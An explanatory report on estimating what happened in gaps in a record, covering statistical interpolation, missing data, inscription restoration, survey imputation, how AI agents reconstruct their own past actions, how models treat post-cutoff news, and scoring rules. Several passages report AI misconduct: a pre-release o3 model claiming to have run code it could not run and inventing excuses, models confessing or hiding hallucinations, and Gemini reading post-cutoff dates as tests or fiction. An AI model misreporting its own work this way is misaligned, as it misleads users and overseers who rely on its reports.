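| 4 | 5.0% | 4.3% |
| 8 | 7.1% | 5.0% |
| 12 | 8.7% | 4.3% |
| 16 | 10.0% | 0% |

The later value narrows the range of likely values in the middle of the gap because it fixes the sum of all sixteen changes. If the rate rose by 2% overall, a 20% rise by month 8 would require a 15% fall afterwards, which is very unlikely. The timing of the changes is still unknown, which leaves the most uncertainty halfway through the gap. The best single estimate for any month lies on the straight line between the two known values.

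Ecologists use the same calculation, called a Brownian bridge, to estimate where an animal went between two recorded positions. Buchin, Sijben and colleagues (2015), in *Deriving movement properties and the effect of the environment*, applied it to bee-eaters migrating through Israel, which researchers had located by radio about every six minutes. The birds' paths spread at 2,965 square metres per second when they flapped and 4,505 when they soared on rising air. Halfway through a six-minute gap, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 520 metres in each direction for flapping and 640 for soaring. The ecologists' version allows for errors in the recorded positions, so the uncertainty doesn't reach zero at the ends of the gap.

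A straight line across the gap can still give a false picture of what happened in between. Buchin and colleagues illustrate this with an animal that crosses an area the line misses. An exchange rate of 1.10 before and after a lost year may have fallen to 0.95 during it. The best estimate for the middle of the year is 1.10, but this doesn't show that the rate held steady. *Is there a single best estimator?*, a comparison of methods for mapping animals' ranges, adds that the assumption of random movement becomes less realistic as the interval grows. For example, a government may have fixed the exchange rate and then released it during a long gap.

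Later evidence can help even more with facts that are either true or false. If finance ministers serve four years on average, a minister has a 69% chance of still being in office eighteen months after the last record. If the record then resumes and she is still there, she almost certainly held the post throughout, because otherwise she would have had to leave and come back. If it resumes with a successor and there was only one change, the handover is equally likely to have happened on any date in the gap, assuming a constant hazard rate. The chance that she was still in office six months into the gap is then two thirds, compared with 88% if the record had not resumed.

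### Why the record is missing

These calculations assume that the gap has nothing to do with what happened in it. In 1976, the statistician Donald Rubin set out when an analyst can safely assume this. For example, if a faulty disk destroys one in ten readings from a server's temperature log, regardless of anything else, the readings are missing completely at random. The average of the surviving readings is then still a fair estimate.

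Readings are missing at random, in Rubin's sense, if the chance of losing one depends only on what the log still shows. The term is misleading, because the losses can follow an obvious pattern. Suppose the server averages 60°C on weekdays and 50°C at weekends, and the logger keeps every weekday reading but loses half of the weekend ones. The surviving readings average 58.3°C. The analyst can correct this by counting each surviving weekend reading twice, which gives the true average of 57.1°C.

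Readings are missing not at random if the chance of losing one depends on the missing value itself, even after the analyst accounts for everything in the log. If the logger shuts down above 90°C, no surviving reading will show the server overheating, and reweighting the surviving readings can't recover the lost ones. The analyst has to find out how the logger fails, because the log alone can't show that its readings are missing at random. The evidence against this would be in the lost readings.

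When an event destroys its own record, a missing record becomes evidence that the event happened, the reverse of the usual rule for silence. Suppose a server crashes in 5% of hours, and the log for an hour vanishes in 60% of crashes but only 2% of normal hours. In 1,000 hours, the expected numbers are:

| | Log kept | Log missing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Normal hour | 931 | 19 | 950 |

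The probability of a crash, given that the log is missing, is

0.05 × 0.60 / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.030/0.049 ≈ 61%

The missing log multiplies the odds of a crash by 30, the ratio of 60% to 2%, so the result depends heavily on how often logs vanish in normal hours. If they vanished in 10% of normal hours, the probability of a crash would be 24%. If an engineer had replaced the disk during that hour, the log would have vanished whether or not there was a crash, and the probability would stay at 5%.

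The records after the gap can often settle the question. Many servers count the time since they last started. If the log resumes with this counter at 30 days, the server didn't restart during the gap, which all but rules out a crash. If the counter shows 20 minutes, the probability of a crash is higher than 61%.

A developer doesn't choose a training cutoff because of what will happen the following month, so the lack of later text is no evidence about later events. But a gap within the training text can be evidence, because what happened may have caused the gap. For example, if a government stops publishing its inflation figures, readers have some reason to suspect that inflation is high.

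### Restoring damaged inscriptions

A hole in an inscription is a closed gap if the words on either side survive. Aeneas, an AI system that Google DeepMind presented in *Nature* in July 2025, estimates the missing letters in a Latin inscription, as well as its date and place of origin. It builds on Ithaca, a system for Greek inscriptions that Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues described in *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks* (2022).

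Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025) describes a model trained on more than 176,000 inscriptions from existing scholarly databases. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, processes the text. Separate networks then restore characters, estimate the date, and choose among 62 Roman provinces. The choice of province also draws on an image of the inscription. Aeneas finds similar inscriptions, which historians call parallels, by representing each inscription as an embedding, a list of numbers that encodes features such as its wording, date and origin. Parallels are useful because Roman inscriptions were full of set phrases. Many epitaphs open with "Dis Manibus", so a stone that preserves "Dis Man" leaves little doubt about the next letters.

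For gaps of up to ten characters, the correct text was among Aeneas's top twenty predictions 73% of the time, or 58% when the length of the gap was unknown. Aeneas identified the right province in 72% of cases and dated texts to within 13 years of historians' date ranges. Google DeepMind also tested 23 historians on 60 inscriptions. Technology Magazine's *Meet Aeneas, Google DeepMind's AI For Decoding Ancient Texts* reports that historians working alone dated the texts to within about 31 years. Overall, historians did best when they had both Aeneas's predictions and its parallels.

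Aeneas gives a probability for each possible date. For the *Res Gestae*, the emperor Augustus's account of his own achievements, the probabilities had a small peak around 10–1 BC and a larger one around AD 10–20, matching the two main views among historians. A single average date could have fallen between the peaks, where neither group places the text. Yannis Assael, one of the developers, calls this "a new way of modeling historical uncertainty" in Science News' *AI reveals new details about a famous Latin inscription*.

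Later tests have been less favourable to these systems. Cullhed and Thörn Cleland (2026), in *Stoicheia*, tested the Greek model released with the Aeneas software. Its top prediction was right for 64.0% of gaps in a standard test, barely more than Ithaca's 63.0%, and for 53.0% in six documents that scholars had edited after the model's training data ended. The accuracy of Cullhed and Thörn Cleland's own model fell by a similar amount, from 74.5% to 64.4%, so the six documents may simply be harder. Aeneas's drop doesn't prove that it had memorised the standard test, because its developers had kept those inscriptions out of the training data.

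Memorisation is a bigger concern for inscriptions that a system was trained on. If Ithaca's training data included an editor's restoration and Ithaca later produces the same words, the match isn't independent support for the editor. Cullhed and Thörn Cleland therefore trained ten versions of their model, each without a different tenth of the inscriptions. A historian can then choose a version that wasn't trained on the text being studied.

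The length of the gap also matters because, as with the exchange rate, the middle of a long gap is far from the evidence on either side. In *Apollo Restore*, McGovern, Dolganov and colleagues (2026) found that gaps of one to three characters made up about 69% of their test data. When they raised the maximum gap from ten to twenty characters and gave each length equal weight, the share of Greek inscriptions for which Ithaca had the right answer among its twenty best guesses fell from 43.0% to 24.1%. Their own model's share fell from 61.0% to 39.3%. They didn't test Aeneas, but its 73% is also for gaps of up to ten characters, so it is little evidence of how Aeneas would do on longer ones.

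All these accuracy figures come from hiding letters that scholars can already read or have restored. Real damage may depend on the content of the text. After the emperor Caracalla had his brother Geta killed in 211, masons across the empire chiselled Geta's name off monuments. A name deliberately removed from an inscription of those years is therefore much more likely to be Geta's than one would expect from how often his name appears in undamaged texts. A model trained only on randomly hidden letters could miss this clue.

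### Estimating missing survey answers

Surveys have similar gaps. The General Social Survey has tracked Americans' opinions since 1972, but it doesn't include every question every time. Kim and Lee's *AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023) describes a model that estimates the missing answers from embeddings of the question, the respondent and the survey period. Kim and Lee use the term "retrodiction" for estimating opinions in skipped years. They tested the model on survey answers they had hidden from it, and compared its estimates for skipped years with other organisations' polls. The model did well on both tests, but only modestly on questions that had never been in the survey.

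One would expect that difference between closed and open gaps. If the survey included a question in 2000 and 2004, the answers from both years limit what people plausibly thought in 2002. If the survey never included the question, the model can use only answers to related questions.

Hiding known answers is an easier test than filling real gaps, because the researchers choose which answers to hide. A survey may drop a question once nearly everyone agrees, or add one when the subject becomes controversial, so the skipped years may differ from the others. Comparing the estimates with outside polls avoids this problem, but only for questions that somebody else asked. The underlying language model may also have learned from articles about how opinion changed in those years, so good estimates for the 1990s don't show that the method would work as well for next year.

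An estimated answer is also less informative than a real one. Rubin's remedy, multiple imputation, is to fill each gap several times with different plausible values and analyse every completed dataset. Suppose five versions put support for a policy at 47%, 48%, 50%, 52% and 53%, and each has an ordinary sampling error of 1.5 points. Rubin's formula adds the variance between the versions, multiplied by 1 + 1/5, to the sampling variance:

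1.5² + 1.2 × 6.5 = 10.05

The standard error is the square root, about 3.2 points. An analyst who filled the gaps once and treated the results as real answers would report 1.5 points, less than half the true uncertainty.

### What did the agent do?

An AI agent can have a closed gap in its knowledge of its own work. For example, software might clear the record of whether the agent sent an invoice on Monday. The agent may still have the user's request from before the gap, and it can inspect the mailbox now.

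If the agent sends 90% of the invoices that users request, it can start from a 90% probability that it sent this one. Suppose the sent-mail folder keeps a copy of 99% of outgoing messages. If the folder contains the invoice, the question is settled. If it doesn't, the probability falls to

0.90 × 0.01 / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10) ≈ 8%

An agent that relied on its usual behaviour would have answered wrongly with some confidence, though checking the folder could have corrected the mistake.

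The agent also has to consider why its notes are missing. Suppose 90% of its sessions succeed, and it saves notes at the end of 95% of successful sessions but only 30% of failed ones, because many failures end the session abruptly. Of 1,000 sessions, 45 successful ones and 70 failed ones will have no notes. If the agent finds no notes from Monday's session, the chance that the session succeeded is 39%. The agent would also overestimate its success rate if it relied on the surviving notes, because 97% of them come from successful sessions.

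Models sometimes invent an account of what they did. In 2025, the research organisation Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, a study of an OpenAI reasoning model. The version Transluce tested had no tool for running code, but it often claimed to have run Python programs, in one case on a laptop outside the chat. When users challenged a wrong result, it made up further explanations, such as a copying error. Transluce suggested several possible causes, including that the model could no longer see its reasoning from earlier turns. If a user asked how it had found a number, it could see the number but not the steps behind it. Because o3 is an older model, the study does not show how often current models invent such accounts.

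OpenAI later fine-tuned a version of GPT-5 to admit when it had broken rules or invented facts. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives the combined results of five tests for hallucination, the invention of false information. The model hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of cases, and hallucinated without admitting it in 2.9%, so it confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations. In another 11% of cases, it confessed when it hadn't hallucinated, so about 22% of its confessions were false. The article also reports that models won't confess to behaviour they don't know is wrong. An agent that has lost its session may have this problem, because it can't compare its account with what it did.

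### Memory tests with unanswerable questions

Several benchmarks test whether an assistant can tell when its record doesn't contain the answer. *LongMemEval* (2024) gives an assistant a long history of conversations with a user and tests it with questions about that history. Most questions require evidence from more than one conversation, and some require evidence from as many as six. The widely used version, LongMemEval-S, has 500 questions, each with a history of about 40 to 60 dated conversations. A larger version has roughly 500 conversations per question.

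*DeferMem* (2026), a study of a newer memory system, explains that 30 of the 500 questions contain a false premise. For example, a user who has only mentioned a dog might ask what she named her cat. The assistant should decline to answer.

Because these questions make up only 6% of the test, the overall score barely reflects how well a system handles them. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026) mentions Agent Zero Memory, a system whose developers reported a score of 95.60% without naming the test version or the model that graded the answers. If that score covers all 500 questions, the system got 22 wrong, and all 22 could have been among the 30 unanswerable ones. The audit also describes a published result from a variant of the test that supplies only the conversations containing the evidence, an average of 1.9 per question, which removes most of the search through irrelevant conversations.

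Scores may also depend on what the researchers tell the assistant. *CALM* (2026) tells the model that some questions may be unanswerable and that it should not guess, which makes those questions easier to pass. *Memanto* (2026) instead adapts an earlier project's prompts, written to prevent refusals on ambiguous questions, and this may make the unanswerable questions harder to pass. Grading adds some uncertainty too, since LongMemEval's automatic grader differed slightly from human experts on these questions.

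Some of LongMemEval's questions are about what the assistant said earlier, but the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can work out what it did from the files and messages it left behind. On unanswerable questions, it gives credit only for a refusal. An agent that replied "I have no record of sending the invoice, but I send about 90% of them" would give useful information, and a test of agents should score that reply separately from a refusal or an invented memory.

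### "I did" and "I probably did"

"I did" implies that the agent has a record of the action, such as a log entry or a sent email, while "I probably did" means that it inferred the action from its habits or the circumstances. The distinction matters even when the probabilities are equal. Suppose an agent runs the tests before 99% of its code changes and has lost the record of one change. It can be 99% confident that it ran the tests, and a log that is right 99% of the time would justify the same confidence. But a user who asks about the tests usually wants to know whether this change was one of the exceptions. A log can show that, whereas an inference from habit gives the same answer for every change.

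An agent that says "I ran the tests" only because it usually does may also stop the user from checking. If it says "I normally run the tests, but I can't find a log for this change," the user has a reason to run them again, which may take only a few minutes. When an action is costly to repeat, such as a payment, the agent should check the bank record before it claims to have paid or pays again.

An agent's guess can also end up recorded as fact. Suppose the agent writes "probably ran the tests" in its notes, and software later condenses this to "ran the tests". When the agent next reads its notes, it can't tell that the statement began as an inference. If each of five successive summaries has a 10% chance of dropping the word "probably", there is a 41% chance that the final summary will lack it. A note such as "tests: inferred, no log found" is harder to misread. Where a log exists, the note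 should give its location so that the agent or the user can open it.

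## How do models respond to reports of events they have no record of?

A language model can learn of an event that happened after its training cutoff only from a report, such as one in a user's message, a supplied document or a search result. Some reports are false, so a model can err by rejecting a true report or accepting a false one. Users have documented several cases of rejection, while formal tests have found acceptance more often.

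### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, American forces attacked Caracas and captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Within hours, Brian Barrett, the executive editor of WIRED magazine, asked several AI systems about the attack. Gary Marcus quotes their replies in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen," and attributed Barrett's confusion to sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity, an AI search engine, also denied the capture. Google's system and Claude did not make this mistake.

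The version of ChatGPT that WIRED used had a training cutoff of September 2024, and the magazine called its answer "expected behavior" for such a system. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) disagrees, because ChatGPT could have searched the web. When researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center gave it the same prompt on 5 January, it searched and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR attributes the wrong answer to routing, the automatic process that decides whether a question needs a search. Marcus got no such denial a couple of hours after Barrett's query and suspected that OpenAI had already patched the problem. A patch and erratic routing would look much the same from outside, and on either account ChatGPT's main fault was its failure to search.

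Perplexity's spokesperson told WIRED that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore devoted less computation to it. The reply correctly stated that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025", but it also said that no credible reporting supported the premise, which was false by then. A system that hasn't searched can give the date of its information and stop there. The correct answers from Claude and Google don't show that those models would have reasoned better without search.

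### A Nobel Prize and a wrong year

Three days later, the philosopher Brian Earp read in the New York Times that María Corina Machado, the Venezuelan opposition leader, had won the Nobel Peace Prize. He asked ChatGPT 5.2 why she had won (Earp, 2026, *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*). ChatGPT replied that she had not, and that he was probably thinking of the Sakharov Prize, which the European Parliament gave her and Edmundo González Urrutia in 2024. When Earp pasted in the newspaper's sentence, ChatGPT called it "factually wrong", suggested that the newspaper had confused the two prizes, and recommended a correction.

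ChatGPT can normally search the web, but the replies Earp quotes cite no web source, so it's unclear whether search was off or the system didn't use it. This matters less for the second reply, because the report was by then in the prompt and the model still rejected it, so its reasoning was also at fault. The Nobel committee had announced the award only three months earlier, in October 2025. A model whose data ended before then had no evidence against the report, only a true fact about another prize that made a mix-up seem plausible. A user might well confuse the two prizes, but a political reporter writing about Machado is much less likely to.

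In the best-known case, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy correctly told Gemini 3 that it was 17 November 2025, the day before Google released the model. According to the account on BusinessGhana, the model's pretraining data ran only through 2024, and it insisted that the year was still 2024. When Karpathy supplied news articles, images and search results, the model accused him of uploading AI-generated fakes and listed the details that supposedly gave them away. He then noticed that he had forgotten to turn on the Google Search tool. Once he did, the model found current news and accepted the date.

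Gemini 3 couldn't look anything up until then, but it should have been almost certain that 2024 was over even before it saw Karpathy's evidence. Its training data ran through 2024, and models are usually released some time after their data ends. Unlike Maduro's capture, the arrival of 2025 was predictable.

### How far a report should move the estimate

Suppose a model gives prior odds of 1 to 1,000 that foreign troops have captured a certain president, and then reads a newspaper report that they have. The strength of the report depends on its likelihood ratio. If the newspaper would report a real capture 90% of the time and would print this story falsely 0.09% of the time, the ratio is 1,000. Then

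posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = 1/1,000 × 1,000 = 1

and the probability is 50%. Now suppose the model also reasons that it would know about such a famous event, and takes *d*, the detection probability, to be 0.99. It multiplies the odds by a further 0.01 and ends up at about 1%. After the cutoff *d* is zero, so the right factor is 1 and the probability should stay at 50%.

The table extends the example to other evidence. It assumes that a user's passing remark is 20 times as likely if the capture happened.

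| Evidence | Correct probability | With the mistaken factor of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| A user's remark | 2% | 0.02% |
| One newspaper report | 50% | 1% |
| Two independent newspaper reports | 99.9% | 91% |

A second independent report multiplies the odds by another 1,000, which is enough to outweigh even the mistaken factor. But newspapers often copy one another. If the second newspaper would print the story 90% of the time when it is true, and 30% of the time when it is false because it copied the first, its likelihood ratio is only 3, and the correct probability rises from 50% to 75%. If it always copies the first, its report doesn't change the probability.

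Karpathy supplied all the articles and images himself. Someone who forges one news article can forge several, so Gemini 3 had some reason not to treat them as independent evidence. Search results are stronger evidence because the user doesn't control them. Still, few people would forge several articles to convince a chatbot what year it is, and Karpathy's claim was more likely true than not even before he offered any evidence.

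Doubt is partly excusable in a model that has only a user's word, since the second row of the table puts the probability at 2%. However, this estimate is very sensitive to its inputs. If tension between the two countries had raised the prior odds to 1 in 100, the probability after the same remark would be 17%. The factor of 20 may also be too low, because people seldom ask why troops captured a president unless they have seen some report of it. A model with a search tool can settle the question in seconds.

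Models also err by treating a report as false just because the event is rare. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) describes a language model that judged videos from their content alone. It flagged a real construction accident as fake on the grounds that the injury, impalement on a steel bar, was "highly improbable".

A lottery shows what is wrong with that reasoning. Any particular winning number might have a chance of 1 in 10 million, yet a newspaper that prints the right number 99% of the time is 99% likely to be right about it. The newspaper is wrong only 1% of the time, and its mistakes could be any of 10 million wrong numbers, so the likelihood ratio is about a billion, which more than makes up for the low prior. The ratio is much smaller for a report that a president has been captured, because hoaxers favor sensational stories over random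 ones. But a model's estimate still has to account for how often people invent such a story, as well as how often such things happen.

### Telling true reports from false ones

A model that can't search and knows nothing about an event can still examine how a claim is written. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tested how much this helps. They took 40 true claims about events after October 2023, when GPT-4o-mini's training data ended, and had GPT-4o write 240 false claims about the same events. GPT-4o-mini, playing simulated American adults, then rated each claim's believability from 1 to 7.

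True claims averaged 4.03 and false ones 3.25. Given a random true claim and a random false one, the model would rank the true one higher about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The false claims for which the model reported no factual basis differed from the true claims by only 0.28 points on average. The researchers showed each claim without a source, which is the evidence a newspaper reader would normally rely on most.

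Guo and colleagues then told the model about persuasion strategies common in misinformation, such as borrowed authority and appeals to fear, and reminded it that persuasive language doesn't make a claim false. Its average rating rose to 4.69 for true claims and fell to 2.63 for false ones. Without the reminder, learning the strategies made another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, less accurate on claims it knew nothing about. Its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, and its rating of false ones didn't fall. GPT-4o wrote every false claim, so some of the gain from combining the strategies with the reminder may come from recognising how GPT-4o writes falsehoods, and human hoaxes might be harder to spot.

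A search tool helps only if the system finds reliable pages and uses them. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online. The chatbots gave it misinformation both before and after it published articles on the subjects. Before publication, a chatbot may have had little to find except the false claim. Afterwards, at least one correction was online, so the lack of a fact-check can't explain the later errors.

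NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* tracked chatbots as they gained web search. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of its questions that they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, while the share to which they responded with a false claim almost doubled, to 35%. Part of that increase came from answering more questions. If the earlier rate was about 18%, false answers rose from about a quarter of the questions the chatbots answered to just over a third.

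### Questions with a false premise

A user can also build a false report into a question without asserting it. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in February 2026 with web search on. The researchers wrote questions from BBC articles published the same day, then altered one detail in some of the questions. One article described nine people who died in an avalanche near Lake Tahoe. The altered question asked who the "six survivors" were, and one of the wrong options listed nine people, six friends and three mountain guides.

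The four models in this test answered 88% to 96% of the unaltered questions correctly. The table shows their results on 100 altered questions each.

| Model | Noticed the false premise | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

Noticing a false premise and answering correctly are partly separate skills. Grok 4 often found the right facts without remarking on the premise, while Claude often flagged the premise and then chose a wrong option. GPT-5's result is the worst for a user because it accepted the false premise 64% of the time, giving no warning. Another model wrote the questions, all in English, to mislead, and all four systems tested now have successors. The percentages therefore show how far a subtle error can mislead a model, but they don't measure how often ordinary users get false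 answers.

The same study measured the opposite mistake, in which a model finds the right evidence but overrides it with its own reasoning or earlier beliefs. This accounted for 123 of the 1,497 errors in the main test, or about 1% of the test's 12,600 answers. This suggests that denials like those about Maduro and the Nobel are uncommon once a system has searched.

Gemini 3 Pro overrode evidence more often than the other models. Overriding evidence accounted for 21% of its errors, compared with 6% to 10% for the others, but only about 28 of its 2,100 answers. It was also the best at detecting false premises. Claude detected nearly as many and overrode evidence less often, so a model can resist false reports without rejecting as many true ones.

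### When supplied text contradicts memory

A knowledge conflict occurs when a document in the prompt contradicts what a model learned in training. Experiments on such conflicts seem to disagree. Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one and found that models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) wrote fluent new passages supporting a wrong answer, and models accepted it about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the difference to coherence. After a simple swap, the rest of the passage still fits the original name, while a newly written passage contains no such clue, so models are more likely to accept it.

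Jeripity Venkata, an independent researcher, tested models on 450 factual questions, such as who directed a certain film. When he put a sentence with a wrong answer before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 followed it 98.4% of the time. The rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0% when the conversation already contained the model's own answer before the contradicting sentence. In Earp's exchange, ChatGPT had likewise denied the prize before it received the newspaper's sentence, and that earlier answer may have made it harder to correct.

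A model can follow a document without treating it as true, for example if it takes the task as a reading exercise. In a further test, the five models followed the false sentence almost every time when told to rely only on the document, but between 6% and 71% of the time when told to use their own knowledge. The 98% and 99% figures came from prompts that gave neither instruction, so they probably overstate how readily these models would accept a false report as fact.

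Models were less likely to follow the false sentence when its subject was famous. Llama 4 Maverick, after giving its own answer, followed the false sentence for 85% of obscure subjects and 54% of popular ones. Trusting training data more for famous subjects makes sense for a film's director, because a fact that appears in thousands of documents is probably right and will stay right, but it works poorly for officeholders such as Maduro, who can be replaced however many documents name them.

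The facts most likely to need updating may also be the hardest to update. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that supplied text was least persuasive for facts that change over time or that people dispute. These traits predicted resistance better than popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when he measured changeability by how often people edited a subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database. But his questions mostly concerned films and books, where an edit seldom means the fact has changed.

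### Late dates as a sign of fiction or a test

Some models respond to a date after their cutoff by treating the whole situation as unreal. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user told the model that it was 3 April 2025. The model's displayed reasoning listed a typing error as the most likely explanation and a test by the user as another possibility. Its reply gave the year as 2024 according to its "internal system clock", though a language model has no such clock. Another user spent time looking for a date fault in a company network because the model repeatedly reported that there was one. A later post notes that AI Studio, Google's site for developers, gives models no tools unless the user enables them.

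Models can still doubt recent events after searching for them. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a user's post about Gemini 3 Pro, reproduces the model's reasoning from February 2026. When the user asked who led the Department of War, the model retrieved real pages from that year. Its reasoning described them as a sign of "alternate reality or satire", but it correctly answered Pete Hegseth. For another question, it treated the stated date of 12 February 2026 as evidence that someone was testing it. When asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, it considered that the user might want a forecast written as news.

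These posts show that two generations of Gemini reason this way, but not how often. The users chose striking examples, and a model's displayed reasoning may not be what determined its answer. The second user said the answers were nearly always reasonable. The tests by Suzgun and colleagues support this, since their questions also stated the date and Gemini 3 Pro got 93.7% right. The model was unusually likely to override retrieved evidence, which would fit the reasoning in the posts, but the study didn't examine whether dates were the cause.

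In the closest controlled experiment, *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) changed only the date in the system prompt of six open models. The questions covered general knowledge, mathematics, coding and following instructions, so the date should not have affected the answers. When the date changed from one to another within 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. The switches largely cancelled out, so accuracy moved by a median of only 2.3 percentage points.

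When researchers searched for dates that hurt performance, they found much larger effects in two Llama models. One scored 36.5 points lower on a general-knowledge test when the prompt set the year as 3846, and dates such as 1941 and 1963 also lowered scores. The researchers attribute these drops mostly to refusals. An odd date can therefore disrupt some models, but past dates did so as well as future ones, and the experiment didn't test whether any model treated the date as fictional.

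Training data could explain the Gemini cases. In text that ends in 2024, every passage that describes 2026 as the present or the past is fiction, a forecast or a mistake. A model trained on that text could easily learn that such dates are a sign of made-up text, although the pattern exists only because the data stops there.

The pattern reverses when people use the model, because every real conversation with a released model takes place after its cutoff. If its developer runs a million test conversations with invented post-cutoff dates and users hold a billion real ones, a conversation with a post-cutoff date has only about a 0.1% chance of being a test. A stated date well before the cutoff would be better grounds for suspicion, since it can't be the true date. Researchers do set such dates, as Qian and colleagues did with GPT-5.

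## How should confidence about an unobserved event be judged?

Suppose a model gives a 69% probability that the finance minister of June 2026 will still be in office in December 2027, and she turns out to have left. Her departure doesn't by itself show that the estimate was wrong, because the model allowed a 31% chance of it. A judge can only assess a 69% estimate alongside many others, with a rule for scoring them and some idea of what information was available to the model. If nobody will ever learn the outcome, the judge can't score the estimate this way and needs another standard.

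### Scoring a probability

The Brier score penalises a forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome. If a forecaster states a probability *q*, the penalty is (1 − *q*)² when the event happens and *q*² when it doesn't. A forecast of 70% receives a penalty of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

Now suppose the forecaster really believes the probability is *p* but states *q*. The expected penalty is

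*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The forecaster can't change the last term. The first is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so stating the real probability gives the lowest expected penalty. If *p* is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 90% and 0.30 for stating 100%.

Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the plain distance from the outcome instead of its square, a forecaster who believed an event was 70% likely would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%, so the rule would reward exaggeration. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule strictly proper if the honest forecast is the only one with the best expected score. Accuracy, the share of yes-or-no guesses that prove right, isn't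 strictly proper either, because it treats 51% and 99% alike. Paleka and colleagues accept it only as a sanity check.

The other common rule is the logarithmic score, which I. J. Good proposed in 1952. Its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who believes the event has probability *p* but reports *q* expects a penalty of −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*). The slope of this expression in *q*, −*p*/*q* + (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), is zero only where *q* equals *p*. So this rule also rewards honesty, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily.

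| Probability given to what happened | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.9 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

Whether the Brier score or the logarithmic score fits better depends on how people use the forecasts. A user might recheck a minister's name only if the chance that it is out of date exceeds some threshold, which depends on how much effort checking takes and how much harm an error would do. Gneiting and Raftery describe a result by the statistician Mark Schervish that connects scores to such thresholds. The Brier score gives every threshold equal weight, while the logarithmic score gives more weight to those near 0 and 1. The logarithmic score is therefore better when the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters, for example when an agent decides whether to repeat a large payment.

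The Brier score, where lower is better, can also hide skill at predicting rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions about even-odds events and 50 about events with a 5% base rate. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly and states the base rate for the others, scoring 0.125. A second forecaster states the base rate for the rare events but cuts the average penalty on the even-odds events from 0.25 to 0.15. This forecaster scores about 0.10 and ranks higher.

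### Calibration is not enough

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and know nothing about individual cases. In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the average Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a short derivation of the Brier score's three parts. Calculating them starts with grouping forecasts that have the same stated probability. Reliability is the average squared difference between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Despite the name, a lower value is better. Resolution is the average squared difference between each group's share and the share of all events that happened, and a higher value is better. Uncertainty is that overall share multiplied by one minus itself, so it is the same for everyone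 who answers the same questions.

Suppose 30 of 100 countries' finance ministries changed hands during a gap. The ministry changed hands in 25 of the 50 countries that held an election and in 5 of the 50 that did not. The table compares three forecasters.

| Stated chance of a change | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for every ministry | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
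| 50% after an election, 10% otherwise | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 80% after an election, 10% otherwise | 0.045 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.215 |

The forecaster who always states 30% and the one who states either 50% or 10% are both perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps a user decide which names to check. The forecaster who states 80% separates the countries as well as the second does, but scores slightly worse than someone who knows only the base rate.

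That forecaster's problem is easy to fix, since anyone who has seen the record can read 80% as 50%. Zhu and Ebert, two specialists in checking weather forecasts, point out that such statistical corrections can always repair reliability but can't improve resolution. A forecaster needs better information to improve resolution. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves this link between information and resolution for proper scores in general. A correction needs testing on new cases because, according to *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, a decomposition calculated from a sample gives too optimistic an estimate of the score that recalibration could reach.

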